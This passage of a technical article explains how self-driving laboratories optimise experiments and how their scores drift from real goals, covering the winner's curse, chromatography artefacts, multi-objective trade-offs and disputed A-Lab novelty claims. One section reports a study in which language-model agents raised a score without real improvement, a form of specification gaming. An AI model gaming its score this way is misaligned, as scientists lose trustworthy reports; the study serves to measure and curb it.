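# Flawed objectives and human oversight in self-driving laboratories

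## How a self-driving laboratory works and how its score can part from its goal

In a self-driving laboratory, software uses the results of earlier experiments to choose the next one, and robots or other automated equipment carry it out. Instruments measure the products, and a program converts the measurements into a number such as yield, purity or cost per gram. This number is the objective, which the software aims to raise or lower. Chemists use these laboratories to tune reactions, materials scientists to grow thin films and mix battery electrolytes, and biologists to engineer proteins.

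A self-driving laboratory automates experiments and uses their results to choose the next ones. Maffettone, Friederich and colleagues (2023), in *What is missing in autonomous discovery*, distinguish it from high-throughput experimentation, where machines run many experiments quickly but people have often designed the whole set in advance. King (2026), in *The Past and Future of AI Scientists*, traces the self-driving design to Eve, a robot for early-stage drug discovery that King's own group described in 2015. Eve used the results from one set of compounds to choose which compounds to test next.

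Self-driving laboratories are attractive because they need fewer experiments, which are slow and expensive. *Benchmarking Self-Driving Labs* (Adesiji, Wang and colleagues, 2025) reviewed published comparisons and found a median acceleration factor of 6, meaning that the reference strategy typically needed about six times as many experiments to make the same progress. The laboratory saves experiments by using a single score to choose them, and that score can stop matching what the scientists wanted.

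### Once round the loop

A campaign is a series of experiments run towards a stated goal within a fixed search space. *Bayesian Optimization for Self-Driving Materials Laboratories* (Wakabayashi and Otsuka, 2026) describes, as an example, a campaign to grow carbon nanotubes from hot gas. The software could set the pressures of ethylene and hydrogen, the amount of water vapour and the temperature. Their permitted ranges made up the search space.

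In each run, the equipment grew nanotubes at the chosen settings while an instrument recorded their Raman spectrum, the pattern of light that a sample scatters under a laser. An analysis program calculated a growth rate from the spectrum. The growth rate went into the dataset with the four settings, and the software refitted its model of how settings relate to growth rate, then used the model to choose the settings for the next run. Within about 100 runs, the campaign found conditions that gave high growth rates.

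A new campaign has no results to learn from, so the first few experiments usually come from random sampling or an evenly spread design. The loop then runs until the money or material runs out, or until the objective stops improving or reaches a target the scientists set in advance.

After the analysis step, the calculation includes only four settings and a growth rate, not the nanotubes themselves. Wakabayashi and Otsuka think that defining the growth rate sometimes matters more than choosing the algorithm, because the method "can only optimize the quantity that is provided".

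### How the software picks the next experiment

The usual method is Bayesian optimisation, which fits a statistical model to past results and uses the model's predictions, together with its uncertainty, to pick the next experiment. It starts from a simple description of a reading:

y = f(x) + ε

Here x stands for the conditions, f(x) for the true response of the material or reaction, and y for the number the software receives in place of f(x). The last term, ε, is noise, which covers instrument fluctuations, differences between samples made in the same way, and errors from the program that analyses the raw data.

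The statistical model is called a surrogate model because it stands in for experiments that nobody has run yet. Most laboratories use a Gaussian process, which assumes that similar conditions give similar results and estimates from the data how similar those results should be. For any untried condition x, it returns a predicted mean, μ(x), and a standard deviation, σ(x), which measures how uncertain the prediction is. σ is small near conditions the laboratory has already tested and large far from them.

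A second formula, the acquisition function, turns those two numbers into a priority. One of the simplest is the upper confidence bound, which the nanotube campaign used:

UCB(x) = μ(x) + κσ(x)

The software runs whichever condition has the highest score, and the constant κ sets how much weight uncertainty gets. Suppose the model predicts a yield of 70% for one untried condition, with a standard deviation of 2 points, and 64% for another, with a standard deviation of 6. If κ is 1, the conditions score 72 and 70, so the laboratory runs the first, whose yield is less uncertain. If κ is 2, they score 74 and 76, so it runs the second. Many campaigns instead use expected improvement, which calculates how much a condition would beat the best reading so far, on average. This rule also balances refining a good region against exploring an unknown one.

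A wrong prediction from the surrogate model does limited harm because the laboratory tests it. If the model overrates a condition, the experiment gives a low reading and the prediction is revised down. *Autonomous Research Agents* (2026), a survey of automated science, describes this as a strength of early materials platforms, which ruled out a film if the model predicted it would conduct well but it measured badly. People who optimise over a fitted model without running the experiment don't get this correction. *Winner's Curse Drives False Promises in Data-Driven Decisions* (2026) constructs a case in which the model is accurate overall, but the option it ranks highest lies where data are sparse and none of the predicted benefit is real.

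So the loop corrects the model against the readings. It has no comparable way of correcting the readings.

### From the goal to the reported success

Four steps separate what scientists want from the success they report. The nanotube campaign is a convenient example, though nothing suggests that it went wrong at any of these steps.

The scientists first have to replace their goal with something they can measure. They presumably want nanotubes that are good for some purpose, and growth rate is a proxy, a measurable stand-in for that goal. Nanotubes that grow fast may still be full of defects, which a score based only on growth rate would not reflect. This kind of mismatch between an objective and the goal behind it is called objective misspecification. It can arise even when the score includes everything the scientists care about. If they want both conductivity and transparency, for example,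 they may use a weighted sum of the two as the score. The weights then set how much of one property can be traded for the other before anyone has seen which combinations are possible.

*The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (2025) describes this problem in terms of a goal G, a proxy M and the discrepancy ξ between them, and examines what happens to G when M is very high. If the two are still correlated there, raising M further helps. In the weak case the correlation disappears, and raising M further doesn't improve G. In the strong case G falls towards its minimum as M rises. A proxy can therefore seem excellent across the ordinary range of experiments but fail at the top of the range, where an optimiser spends most of its time.

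The next step is the instrument reading, which always has some random error and sometimes a consistent bias. Results also drift over long campaigns as source materials run down, deposits build up on chamber walls, and catalysts lose activity, so the same settings stop giving the same result. The recorded conditions can also be wrong. Wakabayashi and Otsuka point out that a heater's set temperature may differ substantially from the temperature at the surface where the film grows. A robot can also fail to carry out a correct command, which is one of several failures King lists in arguing that every link in an automated scientific loop is a potential failure point. In both cases the reading may be accurate, but the dataset pairs it with conditions that never occurred.

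The reading then has to become a single number. A spectrum or diffraction pattern is a curve, so somebody has to decide which part to fit, how to subtract the background and what counts as a valid fit. A run in which the material never formed carries information about the conditions, but a run in which the detector or the analysis failed carries almost none, and Wakabayashi and Otsuka warn against recording both as the same missing value. Storing a failed reading as an ordinary number, such as a yield of zero, is worse, because the surrogate model will be fitted to it as if it were a real measurement.

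At the end of a campaign, a person or a program describes in writing what the best score means. Li (2026), in *The Calibration Turn in AI-Assisted Research*, argues that a result from a self-driving laboratory shows that the workflow made or optimised certain targets under specified experimental criteria. Claims that a material is new, that it is ready for use or that the result reveals a general mechanism need further evidence. Li calls the slide from the weaker claim to the stronger ones "claim drift". Chemistry World's *Are we rushing ahead with AI in the lab?* recounts how other researchers were quick to question a November 2023 report of more than 40 new materials from the A-Lab, an AI-guided laboratory.

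Some of these faults are easier to find than others. Random error shows up when someone repeats an experiment, and drift shows up when the laboratory periodically reruns a reference sample. A proxy that omits part of the goal still produces consistent, repeatable data, so no analysis of the scores will reveal the omission. To find it, someone has to check the proxy against the goal and measure something the proxy leaves out.

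### Error, exploitation and gaming

"The AI cheated" can describe at least three different events in which a self-driving laboratory reports a good score for a bad result.

A measurement error is an error in a single reading, such as when the true yield is 60% and the instrument gives 65%. The same error would have occurred if a student had picked the same conditions at random.

Metric exploitation happens when a search settles on conditions that score well because of a flaw in the objective. The search follows up readings that are too high with more experiments, or reports one of them as the best, and it abandons readings that are too low, so errors in the favourable direction accumulate. None of this requires intent. A Gaussian process with an upper confidence bound has no representation of the true yield apart from the readings, so it cannot tell a real improvement from a false one. A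 search can produce a very misleading result from noise alone, even though the physical world does not scheme against the experimenter, an advantage of science that King describes as "nature is honest".

Deliberate gaming requires an agent that represents the goal separately from the score, recognises that a higher score no longer serves the goal, and raises the score anyway. This possibility is worth taking seriously with laboratory agents, which are language models that plan, run or interpret experiments through software tools, because they may have a written description of what the scientists want. A gap between score and goal does not alone establish gaming, since exploitation produces the same gap. Further evidence might be reasoning in which the agent identifies the flaw and decides to use it, or the agent continuing to pursue the high score after someone has explained that it is false.

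The best numbers on this problem come from simulated optics. In *OPERA*, Xu, Zheng and colleagues (2026) had language-model agents run three kinds of experiment in digital twins, which are software simulations of the real apparatus: shaping a beam of light, reconstructing a three-dimensional surface from projected patterns, and interferometry. Because the experiments were simulated, the researchers had the correct answer and could withhold it from the agents. Some agents received only a performance score after each step. Others also received physical checks, such as whether light had fallen outside the intended region or whether recorded fringes agreed with the measurement model. The researchers then counted the decisions after which the score rose by more than its normal test-to-test variation but performance against the hidden answer did not improve by more than its own tolerance.

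This happened in 23.6 to 39.0% of decisions with the score alone and in 0.9 to 1.9% with the physical checks. The study covered 7,486 valid decisions, and the gap remained under all 25 combinations of tolerances the researchers tried.

Xu and colleagues discuss the result as specification gaming, a common term in AI research for any optimisation of a measured objective that departs from the intended outcome. In the narrower vocabulary used here, the result is strong evidence of exploitation but little evidence about intent. The main experiments ran with the models' reasoning modes switched off, so there is little basis for inferring a motive. In half of the design, the agents were also told to put an immediate rise in the score first, so an agent that did so was following instructions. The most telling result is that the behaviour nearly vanished when the agents received extra information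 about the physics, with the same models and tools. That looks more like agents who could not see the problem than agents who saw it and did not care, although the experiment was not designed to separate the two.

### Twenty equal conditions

A constructed example shows how exploitation can happen without intent. A laboratory tests 20 reaction conditions once each, and every condition has a true yield of 60%. Each reading carries an independent, normally distributed error with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 5 points. The instrument is therefore unbiased, and the average of all 20 readings will be close to 60%.

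Now the software picks the highest reading. A University of Washington table gives the average value of the largest of 20 draws from a standard normal distribution as 1.867, so the winning reading will on average be

60 + 5 × 1.867 ≈ 69.3

If a campaign reports its best reading, the reported yield will be about 69%, nine points above the true yield. The best of the 20 readings will exceed 65% about 97 times in 100, so the overstatement has little to do with bad luck. Testing more conditions increases it, though slowly. The average best reading is about 67.7% among 10 equally good conditions and 70.8% among 39.

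Statisticians call this the optimiser's curse or the winner's curse. Running the winning condition again corrects it. The error in the new reading is independent of the error that made the condition win, so the new reading averages 60% rather than 69%. The average of four new runs varies around 60% with a standard deviation of only 2.5 points, which would make a claim of 69% very hard to sustain.

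That average is unbiased only if it leaves out the runs used to choose the winner. If the laboratory pools the original 69.3% with the four fresh results, it gets about 61.9%, which is too high because it still includes the lucky reading. If it instead runs all 20 conditions four times each and chooses the best average, the winner's figure is still too high, at about 64.7%, and the process takes 80 experiments instead of 24.

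A well-fitted surrogate model gives some protection against flukes even before the laboratory repeats a measurement. Given 20 readings scattered around 60% and a realistic allowance for noise, a Gaussian process will predict something near 60% everywhere. If the noise is set to zero, the fitted curve has to pass through every reading, including the 69%. *Improving Adaptive Seamless Designs through Bayesian optimization* (2021) therefore recommends picking the winner by the surrogate's predicted mean and then evaluating it again independently. Some campaigns forbid the software to repeat a condition so that it keeps trying new recipes, which is reasonable but removes the easiest way to catch a fluke.

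Real conditions do differ, of course, and then the best reading is partly deserved. Hu and Tang (2026), in *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops*, give the arithmetic. Let s be the spread of the true values and e the spread of the errors. With independent errors, the share of the winner's apparent lead that is real is

s² / (s² + e²)

In the constructed example s is zero, so none of the lead is real. If the true yields also vary around an average of 60%, with a standard deviation of 5 points, the winning condition's reading will average about 73% and its true yield about 67%. The search has found a better-than-average condition, but the reading overstates its yield by six or seven points. This situation is more common, and it is a reason to keep the winning condition but distrust its score.

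Hu and Tang tested the effect on language models that rewrite their own instructions and keep any version that scores better on a small set of questions. The final score exceeded accuracy on fresh questions by 13 to 20 points when the set had 16 questions, and by 1 to 5 points when it had 256. Rescoring on 64 questions not used in the selection removed the bias on average. A single estimate could still be off by about 6 points, so a fresh check also needs enough repeats.

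Some laboratories already work this way. Wakabayashi and Otsuka describe a search through 720 battery electrolytes in which researchers built five separate cells for each of the five highest-ranked formulations. These formulations lasted about 200 to 235 cycles on average, compared with roughly 60 to 185 for three formulations from the literature. Noise may also differ between conditions, and the noisier ones then rank at the top more often than they should. *Batch Bayesian Optimization for Replicable Experimental Design* (2023) deals with this by giving noisier conditions more repeats, so that every average is equally reliable.

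Repeating a measurement averages out errors that vary from run to run, but not an error that recurs in every run. Suppose one of the 20 conditions has a true yield of 60% but produces a by-product that the instrument counts as product, adding 10 points to every reading. After 100 runs, its average will be about 70%, with a standard error of half a point, so the extra runs will make the wrong figure look more reliable. *Decision System Engineering* (2026) notes that when biases differ between candidates, picking the one with the highest score selects for bias as well as luck. Someone has to measure the product in a different way to find out which condition is biased.

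## Yield and purity scores in automated reaction optimisation

Counting a by-product as product, as the instrument did in the last example, is a common risk with liquid chromatography. This is a standard way to analyse a chemical reaction, and many automated reactors get their score from it. A pump pushes a small sample through a packed column. Different compounds take different times to get through, and a detector at the end measures how much ultraviolet light each one absorbs. The result is a chromatogram, a plot of absorbance against time with one peak per compound if the separation works. Software identifies a compound by when its peak appears and estimates the amount from the area under the peak.

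### Area percent and yield

For a given injection, the area of a peak is roughly

A = k × n

Here n is the amount of the compound and k is its response factor, which depends on how strongly it absorbs at the chosen wavelength. Equal amounts of two compounds can therefore give peaks of very different sizes, and a compound that hardly absorbs gives almost no peak.

The quickest score is area percent, the product's peak area divided by the total area of all peaks. It needs no reference samples, but it is a fair measure of purity only if every compound gives a peak and the response factors are similar.

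A yield takes more work. It is the amount of product as a percentage of the most that the starting material could have made, so the software needs an amount and not just a share. Chemists first inject known amounts of pure product and plot peak area against amount, which gives a calibration curve. They often also add an internal standard, a fixed amount of some unrelated compound, to every sample. The software then calculates

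n(product) = n(standard) × [A(product) / A(standard)] × [k(standard) / k(product)]

If the robot injects 5% too little, both areas fall by 5% and the ratio stays the same.

Calibration requires a pure sample of the product, which nobody has when the reaction is meant to make something new. Seifrid, Pollice and colleagues (2022), in *Autonomous Chemical Experiments*, call it impractical to calibrate every possible product in such work, and warn that measuring them all at one wavelength can easily give wrong concentrations. A search can still run without calibration, because it only has to rank conditions. Pilon, Savino and colleagues (2026), in *A flexible and affordable self-driving laboratory for automated reaction optimization*, describe RoboChem-Flex, a platform that costs about $5,000 in its simplest form. In one campaign, which used enzymes to convert a diketone into an alcohol, the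 software maximised the alcohol's raw peak area with no reference sample. If the injections are equal, a larger peak means more of the alcohol, but nobody can tell from the peak area alone whether the yield is 30% or 90%.

### Two ways to read 90%

Both of the following examples are constructed. In the first, a reactor starts with 100 units of starting material and the objective is area percent. Under condition A, 54 units become product, 6 stay unreacted and 40 turn into by-products that do not absorb at the detector's wavelength. If product and starting material have the same response factor, the score is

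54 / (54 + 6) = 90%

Area percent can overstate yield because it divides the product by the total of whatever the instrument detected, which leaves out any material it missed. In an example where 100 units of starting material go into each reaction, the instrument detects only 60 units under condition A, and 54 of them are product. The area percent is 90%, but the true yield is 54%. Under condition B, 80 units become product and 20 stay unreacted, so the area percent and the yield are both 80%. The optimiser ranks A above B and runs its next experiments near A. Repeating A gives 90% again, so repetition doesn't reveal the error. A mass balance, in which chemists compare all the material they can account for with what went in, would reveal it, because they would find only 60 of the 100 units under condition A.

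In the second example the objective is a properly calibrated yield, but the internal standard has lost 20% of its signal, perhaps because some of it evaporated from a hot vial. The true yield is 72%. The software divides by a standard peak that is only 80% of its proper size and reports

72 / 0.8 = 90%

If the same loss occurs in every run, all the yields rise by a quarter and their order stays the same, so the campaign still finds the right conditions but overstates their yield. It is worse if the standard evaporates only in hot runs, because a hot reaction with a true yield of 72% then measures 90% and beats a cool one with a true yield of 80%, and the search moves towards higher temperatures. A true yield above 80% in a hot run would reveal the fault, since it would measure more than 100%. Adding the standard after the reaction avoids exposing it to the reaction conditions.

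The ratio of the product's peak to the standard's can also give a wrong yield when the standard is intact. Vallet, Cortés-Borda and Felpin (2024), in *Expanding Analytical Horizons*, worked with a flow reactor whose samples reached the column at varying concentrations. They prepared a mixture equivalent to 100% yield, with m-xylene as the standard. The ratio was 1.97 in the undiluted solution and 2.93 after 90% dilution, although dilution does not change the proportions of the mixture. The errors in the two peaks did not cancel, because response factors can shift with concentration and absorbance is not always proportional to it.

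Vallet and colleagues addressed this with a calibration surface, fitted to 32 measurements, that accounts for the standard's own signal as well as the ratio. Using it, they raised the yield of a ring-forming reaction from 13% to 90% in 30 experiments. They then recalculated the yields with five ordinary calibration curves, each made at a different dilution. The curves disagreed most at high yields, where an optimiser makes its final choices. They conclude that any of the five would have led the search along a significantly different path. This inference is reasonable, but they did not test it by rerunning the search with an ordinary curve.

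The software also prompted the chemist in charge to confirm any peak that had moved too far, and the chemist repeated the reaction before accepting the reading. The column had no temperature control, so peaks drifted during the day and the software could otherwise have mistaken one compound for another.

### Overlapping peaks, and a count of zero

Another fault occurs when two compounds leave the column together. *Open-Source Chromatographic Data Analysis for Reaction Optimization and Screening* (Haas, Lübbesmeyer and colleagues, 2023) describes a case from a live campaign. A Bayesian optimiser chose the base, solvent, time and temperature to maximise the yield of a reaction that attached a butyl group to 2-pyridone. One of the three bases, DBU, also reacted with the butylating reagent, producing an unexpected by-product whose peak overlapped the product's peak in every run that used DBU.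 Those runs included the best one, at 100 °C in toluene for an hour.

Software that measured the whole peak would have counted by-product as product. The group's program, MOCCA, used the full ultraviolet and visible spectrum recorded at each moment. Because the two compounds absorb differently, the program could split the peak and send a corrected yield to the optimiser. The chemists then ran separate batch reactions with every combination of base and solvent to check the outcome. DBU was the best base even after the correction, so a search on uncorrected yields might well have found the same conditions but reported too high a yield.

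The correction still misses some impurities. Haas and colleagues tested it on 1,000 simulated pairs of product and impurity, each at three degrees of similarity between the two spectra. The peaks overlapped in 914 pairs. The program passed 118 of these as pure when the spectra were very similar, and 24 when they were unrelated. In those cases chemists need a slower or better separation, because no analysis of the existing data will tell the peaks apart.

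A literature search of three queries found no documented campaign in which an optimiser settled on an analytical artefact. The nearest case is the butylation campaign, where the software caught the problem. Finding none in so brief a search is weak evidence that such failures are rare. Published papers are also unlikely to show them, because a group that discovers an artefact has good reason to fix the method and rerun the campaign before publishing, and would report one it missed as a good yield.

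### Sampling until the reaction levels off

Even a perfect chromatogram describes a reaction only at the moment the robot took the sample. Laboratories that run many small batch reactions typically sample them all at a fixed time, when fast reactions may have finished but slow ones may not have. *Dynamic sampling in autonomous process optimization* (Christensen, Xu and colleagues, 2024) describes how chemists at Merck and the University of British Columbia instead sampled each reaction until it levelled off.

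The chemists' reaction uses light to add one bromine atom to a pyridazinone, a ring compound, making an intermediate for pharmaceuticals. A second bromine can attach to the product and turn it into an unwanted dibrominated compound, a loss the chemists call decomposition. Acids speed up the reaction considerably. Without one, it stalled at about 50 area percent after six hours, whereas with a little phosphoric acid it reached 79 area percent in an hour and a half.

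Before the campaigns began, the chemists noticed that several reactions stopped with starting material left over. The chromatograms did not show why, because the brominating reagent, NBS, and the compound it leaves behind barely absorb ultraviolet light. NMR spectroscopy, which detects both, showed that about a fifth of the NBS had broken down before the light came on, just from being mixed with the starting material. The group then kept each ingredient in its own stock solution.

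They also ran the same conditions repeatedly to see whether the robot gave the same curve. At first it did not, because some stock solutions were so concentrated that they contained undissolved solid, and the needles delivered uneven amounts. An optimiser would have treated the resulting differences as effects of the reaction conditions. Diluting the solutions fixed the problem.

During a run, the robot lit the mixture for two minutes, switched the light off, analysed a small sample and repeated the cycle. The dark pauses did no harm, since NMR had shown no change over ten minutes without light. Sampling stopped when two successive readings, Y, satisfied

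|Y(t) − Y(t−1)| ≤ 1.96 × √2 × σ

Here σ is the standard deviation of readings from a reaction that has levelled off. The factor √2 is there because the difference between two noisy readings is noisier than either reading, and the factor 1.96 sets a limit that random noise alone would stay within 95% of the time. If σ were 1 point, a change of less than about 2.8 points would count as a plateau. The robot took at most 12 samples, which corresponds to 24 minutes of light.

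On 184 earlier reaction curves, this rule labelled 170 plateaus correctly. Nine of the 14 errors were false positives, which in a live run would bring back the problem of sampling too early. The rule also compares only neighbouring readings, so it can label a slow decline as a plateau. With σ at 1 point, a reaction losing one point of product per minute would change by only two points between samples and fall within the limit.

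The search space included two brominating reagents, eight additives, two solvents, the amounts of reagent and additive, the temperature and five levels of light. The objective was the product's area percent at the plateau. The group ran three campaigns of 46, 34 and 48 runs, using different algorithms. The best conditions reached 85 area percent.

Runs 19 and 39 of the first campaign show how a fixed sampling time would have skewed the search. Run 19 was ahead after four minutes, but it then lost product to decomposition and levelled off at ten minutes. Run 39 kept improving and levelled off at twelve minutes, well above run 19. Sampling every run at four minutes would have given run 19 the higher score because it was faster. The surrogate model would then have predicted high scores for similar conditions, and the search would have tried more of them. It would most likely have favoured large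 amounts of strong acid, which characteristically produced a rapid rise followed by decomposition.

Christensen and colleagues did not run a comparison campaign with fixed-time sampling, so their evidence shows that the choice of sampling time can reverse the ranking of runs, but not that it can make a search fail. Scoring the plateau favours mixtures that can sit in a reactor without spoiling. These chemists wanted such mixtures for a process they hoped to scale up, but a manufacturer able to stop the reaction at exactly four minutes might prefer run 19.

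Area percent was a proxy here too, but the chemists' earlier experiments had shown that it correlated very well with the actual yield in solution. A close correlation means that area percent can rank conditions reliably, even if it differs from the yield. In a separate scale-up, which used the conditions from the repeatability tests rather than the optimum, the chemists measured 69% product, 13% dibrominated compound and 5% starting material, which together account for 87% of the material. If the detector responded equally to all three compounds, the product's area percent would be 69/87, or about 79%, ten points above its yield. It would therefore be a mistake to read the campaign's 85 area percent as an 85% yield.

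### Costs outside the score

Two different recipes tied at 85 area percent. One used a trace of sulfuric acid for 8 minutes at 5 °C, and the other used a larger amount of lactic acid for 20 minutes at 15 °C. After looking at the curves, the chemists favoured lactic acid because purity stayed high across the whole range of amounts tested, with little decomposition. That tolerance is valuable because a factory cannot control every quantity exactly, but the objective contained no term for it. Both recipes also used 1.5 equivalents of NBS, the most the search allowed. Extra reagent costs money and has to be disposed of, but the objective did not penalise its use.

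When an optimiser maximises a single score, a small gain in that score outweighs any amount of waste, time or impurity that the score leaves out, within the limits of the search space. *A Brief Introduction to Chemical Reaction Optimization* (Taylor, Pomberger and colleagues, 2023) gives an example from a planned set of 17 experiments, run without a self-driving loop. High temperature, long reaction time and a large excess of one reagent gave the highest yield of the desired product, 93%, but also the most of the main impurity. Whether that is acceptable depends on how hard the impurity is to remove, which the yield doesn't measure.

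Chemists have three common ways of bringing such costs back into the objective. A constructed set of three recipes helps to compare them:

| Recipe | Yield | Purity |
|---|---|---|
| A | 90% | 50% |
| B | 68% | 68% |
| C | 50% | 90% |

A weighted sum multiplies each objective by a weight and adds the results, so the optimiser can take a known drawback into account while still maximising a single number. Pilon and colleagues used one to optimise a reaction that attaches a trifluoromethyl group to a pyrrole, weighting yield and short reaction time nine to one. The search found a 71% yield in two minutes, the shortest time it could choose. The effect of the weighting depends on how the two terms are scaled. If both run from 0 to 100 across their permitted ranges, and the time range is 2 to 30 minutes, then cutting the time from 30 minutes to 2 raises the score as much as about 11 extra points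 of yield. Someone ought to approve that trade-off, stated in minutes and points of yield, before the campaign starts.

A weighted sum can also miss good compromises. If w is the weight on yield and 1 − w the weight on purity, recipe A scores 50 + 40w, recipe C scores 90 − 40w and recipe B always scores 68. At least one of A and C scores 70 or more whatever the weight, so adjusting the weights can never make B the top-scoring recipe, even if a chemist would prefer it.

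A threshold can make the search pick B, for example if the chemist requires a yield of at least 65% and then maximises purity. Thresholds suit requirements that are real limits, such as the maximum impurity a regulator will accept. However, noise can cause errors when a yield is close to the threshold. If yield readings have a standard deviation of 5 points, a single reading of B will fall below 65% about 27 times in 100, and the search will wrongly reject it. Seifrid and colleagues describe a softer version called Chimera. The user ranks the objectives and gives each a tolerance, and the method improves a less important objective only if the more important ones do not get substantially worse. It suits people who know their priorities but could not say how much of one objective they would trade for another.

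The third approach postpones the choice by searching for the Pareto front, the set of results in which no objective can improve without another getting worse. All three recipes belong to it. One way to search for the front is to maximise the area it covers on a plot of the two objectives. Measured from zero on both axes, A and C together cover 6,500 square units. Adding B brings the total to 6,824, so finding this compromise raises the score, whereas the weighted sum did not select it. With more than two objectives, the same quantity is called a hypervolume.

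Pilon and colleagues used this method on a pyridine that can take up one or two ethyl groups. They wanted to maximise the product with one group and minimise the product with two. After 31 runs beyond the initial set, the search had found conditions that gave a 58% yield with 94% selectivity for the single addition. In another campaign, they looked for trade-offs between yield and two measures of the product's three-dimensional structure. People still have to choose a point on the front, but they can do so after seeing which trade-offs are achievable.

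Pareto methods help only with objectives that someone has thought to measure. Chen (2025), in *Automatic Reaction Condition Optimization for Organic Chemistry*, points out that chemists also care whether a recipe will work on a broad range of other starting materials, but struggle to express this as a number. A campaign on one compound can produce an excellent Pareto front and still yield a recipe that is no use for the next compound.

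Nor does adding objectives correct a faulty reading of any of them. For that, chemists can make the product on a larger scale and measure it again. The RoboChem-Flex campaigns allow four such comparisons:

| Reaction | Best result in the campaign | After scale-up |
|---|---|---|
| Adding a trifluoromethyl group | 71% yield | 70% yield |
| Adding one ethyl group | 58% yield, 94% selectivity | 42% yield, 94% selectivity |
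| Replacing hydrogen with deuterium | 70% ± 10% yield, 71% deuterium | 52% yield, 64% deuterium |
| Light-driven ring formation | over 99% yield | 80% yield |

The first pair agrees closely, which is good evidence for the campaign's NMR readings. The other three yields fell by 16 to 20 points. Purification loses some product and a larger reaction can behave differently, so the gaps are not simply measurement errors. The winner's curse may also account for some of the drop. The deuterium campaign used a cheap, home-built Raman instrument. The group measured its error beforehand and gave that error to the surrogate model to guard against lucky readings.

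## The A-Lab and the automatic identification of new compounds

An automated reactor that makes a known product only has to measure the amount, but a laboratory that looks for new compounds also has to identify what it has made. The A-Lab, a self-driving laboratory at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory in California, did both automatically for inorganic powders. *An autonomous laboratory for the accelerated synthesis of novel materials* (Szymanski, Rendy and colleagues, 2023) reported that the A-Lab had made 41 novel compounds from a list of 58 targets in 17 days. Other chemists soon disputed the result. In January 2026 the group corrected the paper, reducing the count to 36 and removing the word "novel" from the title.

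### From a database entry to a success

The targets came from the Materials Project, a database of calculated crystal structures and energies. The group selected materials that were not in the Inorganic Crystal Structure Database (ICSD), which has about 200,000 entries on known crystals. The calculations also had to show that each target was stable, or within 0.01 electronvolts per atom of being stable. The group then discarded any composition that appeared in a standard handbook or in a set of recipes that software had extracted from more than 24,000 publications. After a check for stability in air, 146 candidates remained, and the group chose 58 with readily available starting materials.

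For each target, a program proposed up to five recipes by analogy with published ones. For one magnesium nickel phosphate, for example, the closest match it found was a barium magnesium phosphate, so it copied that recipe but replaced the barium carbonate with nickel oxide. A second program suggested the temperature. Robots mixed the powders, heated them in a furnace for four hours, ground up the product and put it in an X-ray diffractometer.

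A diffractometer directs X-rays at a powder and records how strongly the powder scatters them at each angle. Regularly spaced layers of atoms produce peaks at particular angles, which gives each crystalline compound, or phase, a characteristic pattern. The pattern of a mixture is the sum of its phases' patterns.

The A-Lab interpreted these patterns in two stages. First, a neural network selected the phases most likely to be present from the target and known crystals made of the same elements. Then Rietveld refinement, a standard method, calculated the pattern those phases should give and adjusted quantities such as the spacing of the atoms, the size of the particles and the amount of each phase until the calculated pattern matched the measured one as closely as possible. Another neural network selected which quantities to adjust. The final fit gave the target's share of the sample by weight,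 which the group called the yield.

This yield was the objective. If the target made up more than 50% of the sample, the A-Lab stopped working on it. Otherwise, an algorithm called ARROWS3 examined which unwanted compounds had formed and proposed recipes that should avoid them, until it had no more to propose.

The supplement to the corrected paper, *An autonomous laboratory for the accelerated synthesis of inorganic materials*, describes one such search, for the calcium iron phosphate CaFe₂P₂O₉. Four recipes at 1,100 °C gave glassy samples containing little of the target. At 800 °C the same ingredients formed two simpler phosphates, which had little tendency to combine into the target because doing so would release very little energy. ARROWS3 proposed two new sets of ingredients. One formed a different intermediate, which would release nearly ten times as much energy when it reacted to form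 the target. At 1,000 °C this recipe gave a yield of 75%, and the search ended.

The published total of 41 did not follow the 50% rule exactly. *Challenges in High-Throughput Inorganic Materials Prediction and Autonomous Synthesis* (Leeman, Liu and colleagues, 2024), the main critique of the work, reports that the total includes seven targets the A-Lab group itself classified as "partial successes", which made up less than half of the sample. The group made two more targets by regrinding and reheating samples by hand, which brought the total to 43.

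People also intervened when an automatic fit was poor. If they suspected the metal atoms in the crystal were disordered, they fitted a disordered version of the target instead. They still counted the result as a success, provided the crystal structure and overall composition were the same. Szymanski and colleagues disclosed this rule near the end of their methods section, and much of the dispute was about it.

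### Order and disorder in crystals

A crystal is an arrangement of atoms that repeats in three dimensions. Table salt has one set of positions, or sites, for sodium and another for chlorine. Potassium can replace some of the sodium, and the two metals are then distributed randomly over the same sites, which still form a regular grid. Chemists call this random distribution compositional disorder. In an ordered crystal with the same ingredients, each metal has its own sites.

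Crystallographers can describe a shared site with fractions, such as 75% magnesium and 25% nickel. The usual calculations of a crystal's energy need a whole atom on every site, so the Materials Project lists only ordered structures, even for materials that are disordered in practice.

This can mislead anyone who uses the database to look for new materials. Suppose chemists made a disordered compound in 1985 and the ICSD lists it as disordered. The Materials Project may contain an ordered version with the same composition, marked "theoretical" because nobody has measured it. A program that searches for stable crystals missing from the ICSD will identify the ordered version as new. A laboratory that mixes and heats the right ingredients may then make the 1985 material again.

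X-ray diffraction can sometimes tell the two apart. If two metals A and B take up alternating sites, the pattern of repetition changes and extra peaks appear. If the atoms otherwise stay in place, the intensity of an extra peak is roughly proportional to

(f_A − f_B)²

Here f measures how strongly each metal ion scatters X-rays, which depends mainly on its number of electrons. Magnesium ions (Mg²⁺) have 10 electrons and nickel ions (Ni²⁺) have 26, so ordering them produces visible peaks. In Sn₂Sb₂Pb₄O₁₃, one of the A-Lab's reported successes, tin and antimony are supposed to be ordered, but their ions have 46 electrons each, so ordering them adds almost nothing to the pattern.

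Leeman and colleagues calculated the X-ray diffraction patterns of the predicted tin compound and of a disordered version that chemists had described in 1986, and found them almost identical. They could also fit the A-Lab's measured pattern with the disordered version plus some tin oxide.

The effect of such a measurement on the case for a new material can be written as

odds after = odds before × P(pattern | ordered) / P(pattern | disordered)

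For the tin compound, the last ratio is close to 1, so even a perfect match to the ordered structure would barely change the odds. Before the experiment, those odds already favoured a material that chemists know how to make.

Sometimes a scan could have helped distinguish the predicted compound from a known one but did not cover the right angles. The predicted ordered form of MgV₄Cu₃O₁₄ has a peak at 9.3° that the known disordered form lacks, but the A-Lab's scans began at 10° and so missed it.

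### The 2024 critique

According to Chemistry World (2024), the critique began soon after the paper appeared in November 2023, when Robert Palgrave, a materials chemist at University College London, wrote on X that the paper had "very serious problems". Leslie Schoop, a materials chemist at Princeton University, suggested a fuller analysis, and she, Palgrave and their co-authors went through all 43 reported compounds. They sorted the faults into four kinds and counted them among the 36 compounds that the A-Lab group had classed as full successes.

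| Fault | Cases out of 36 | Example |
|---|---|---|
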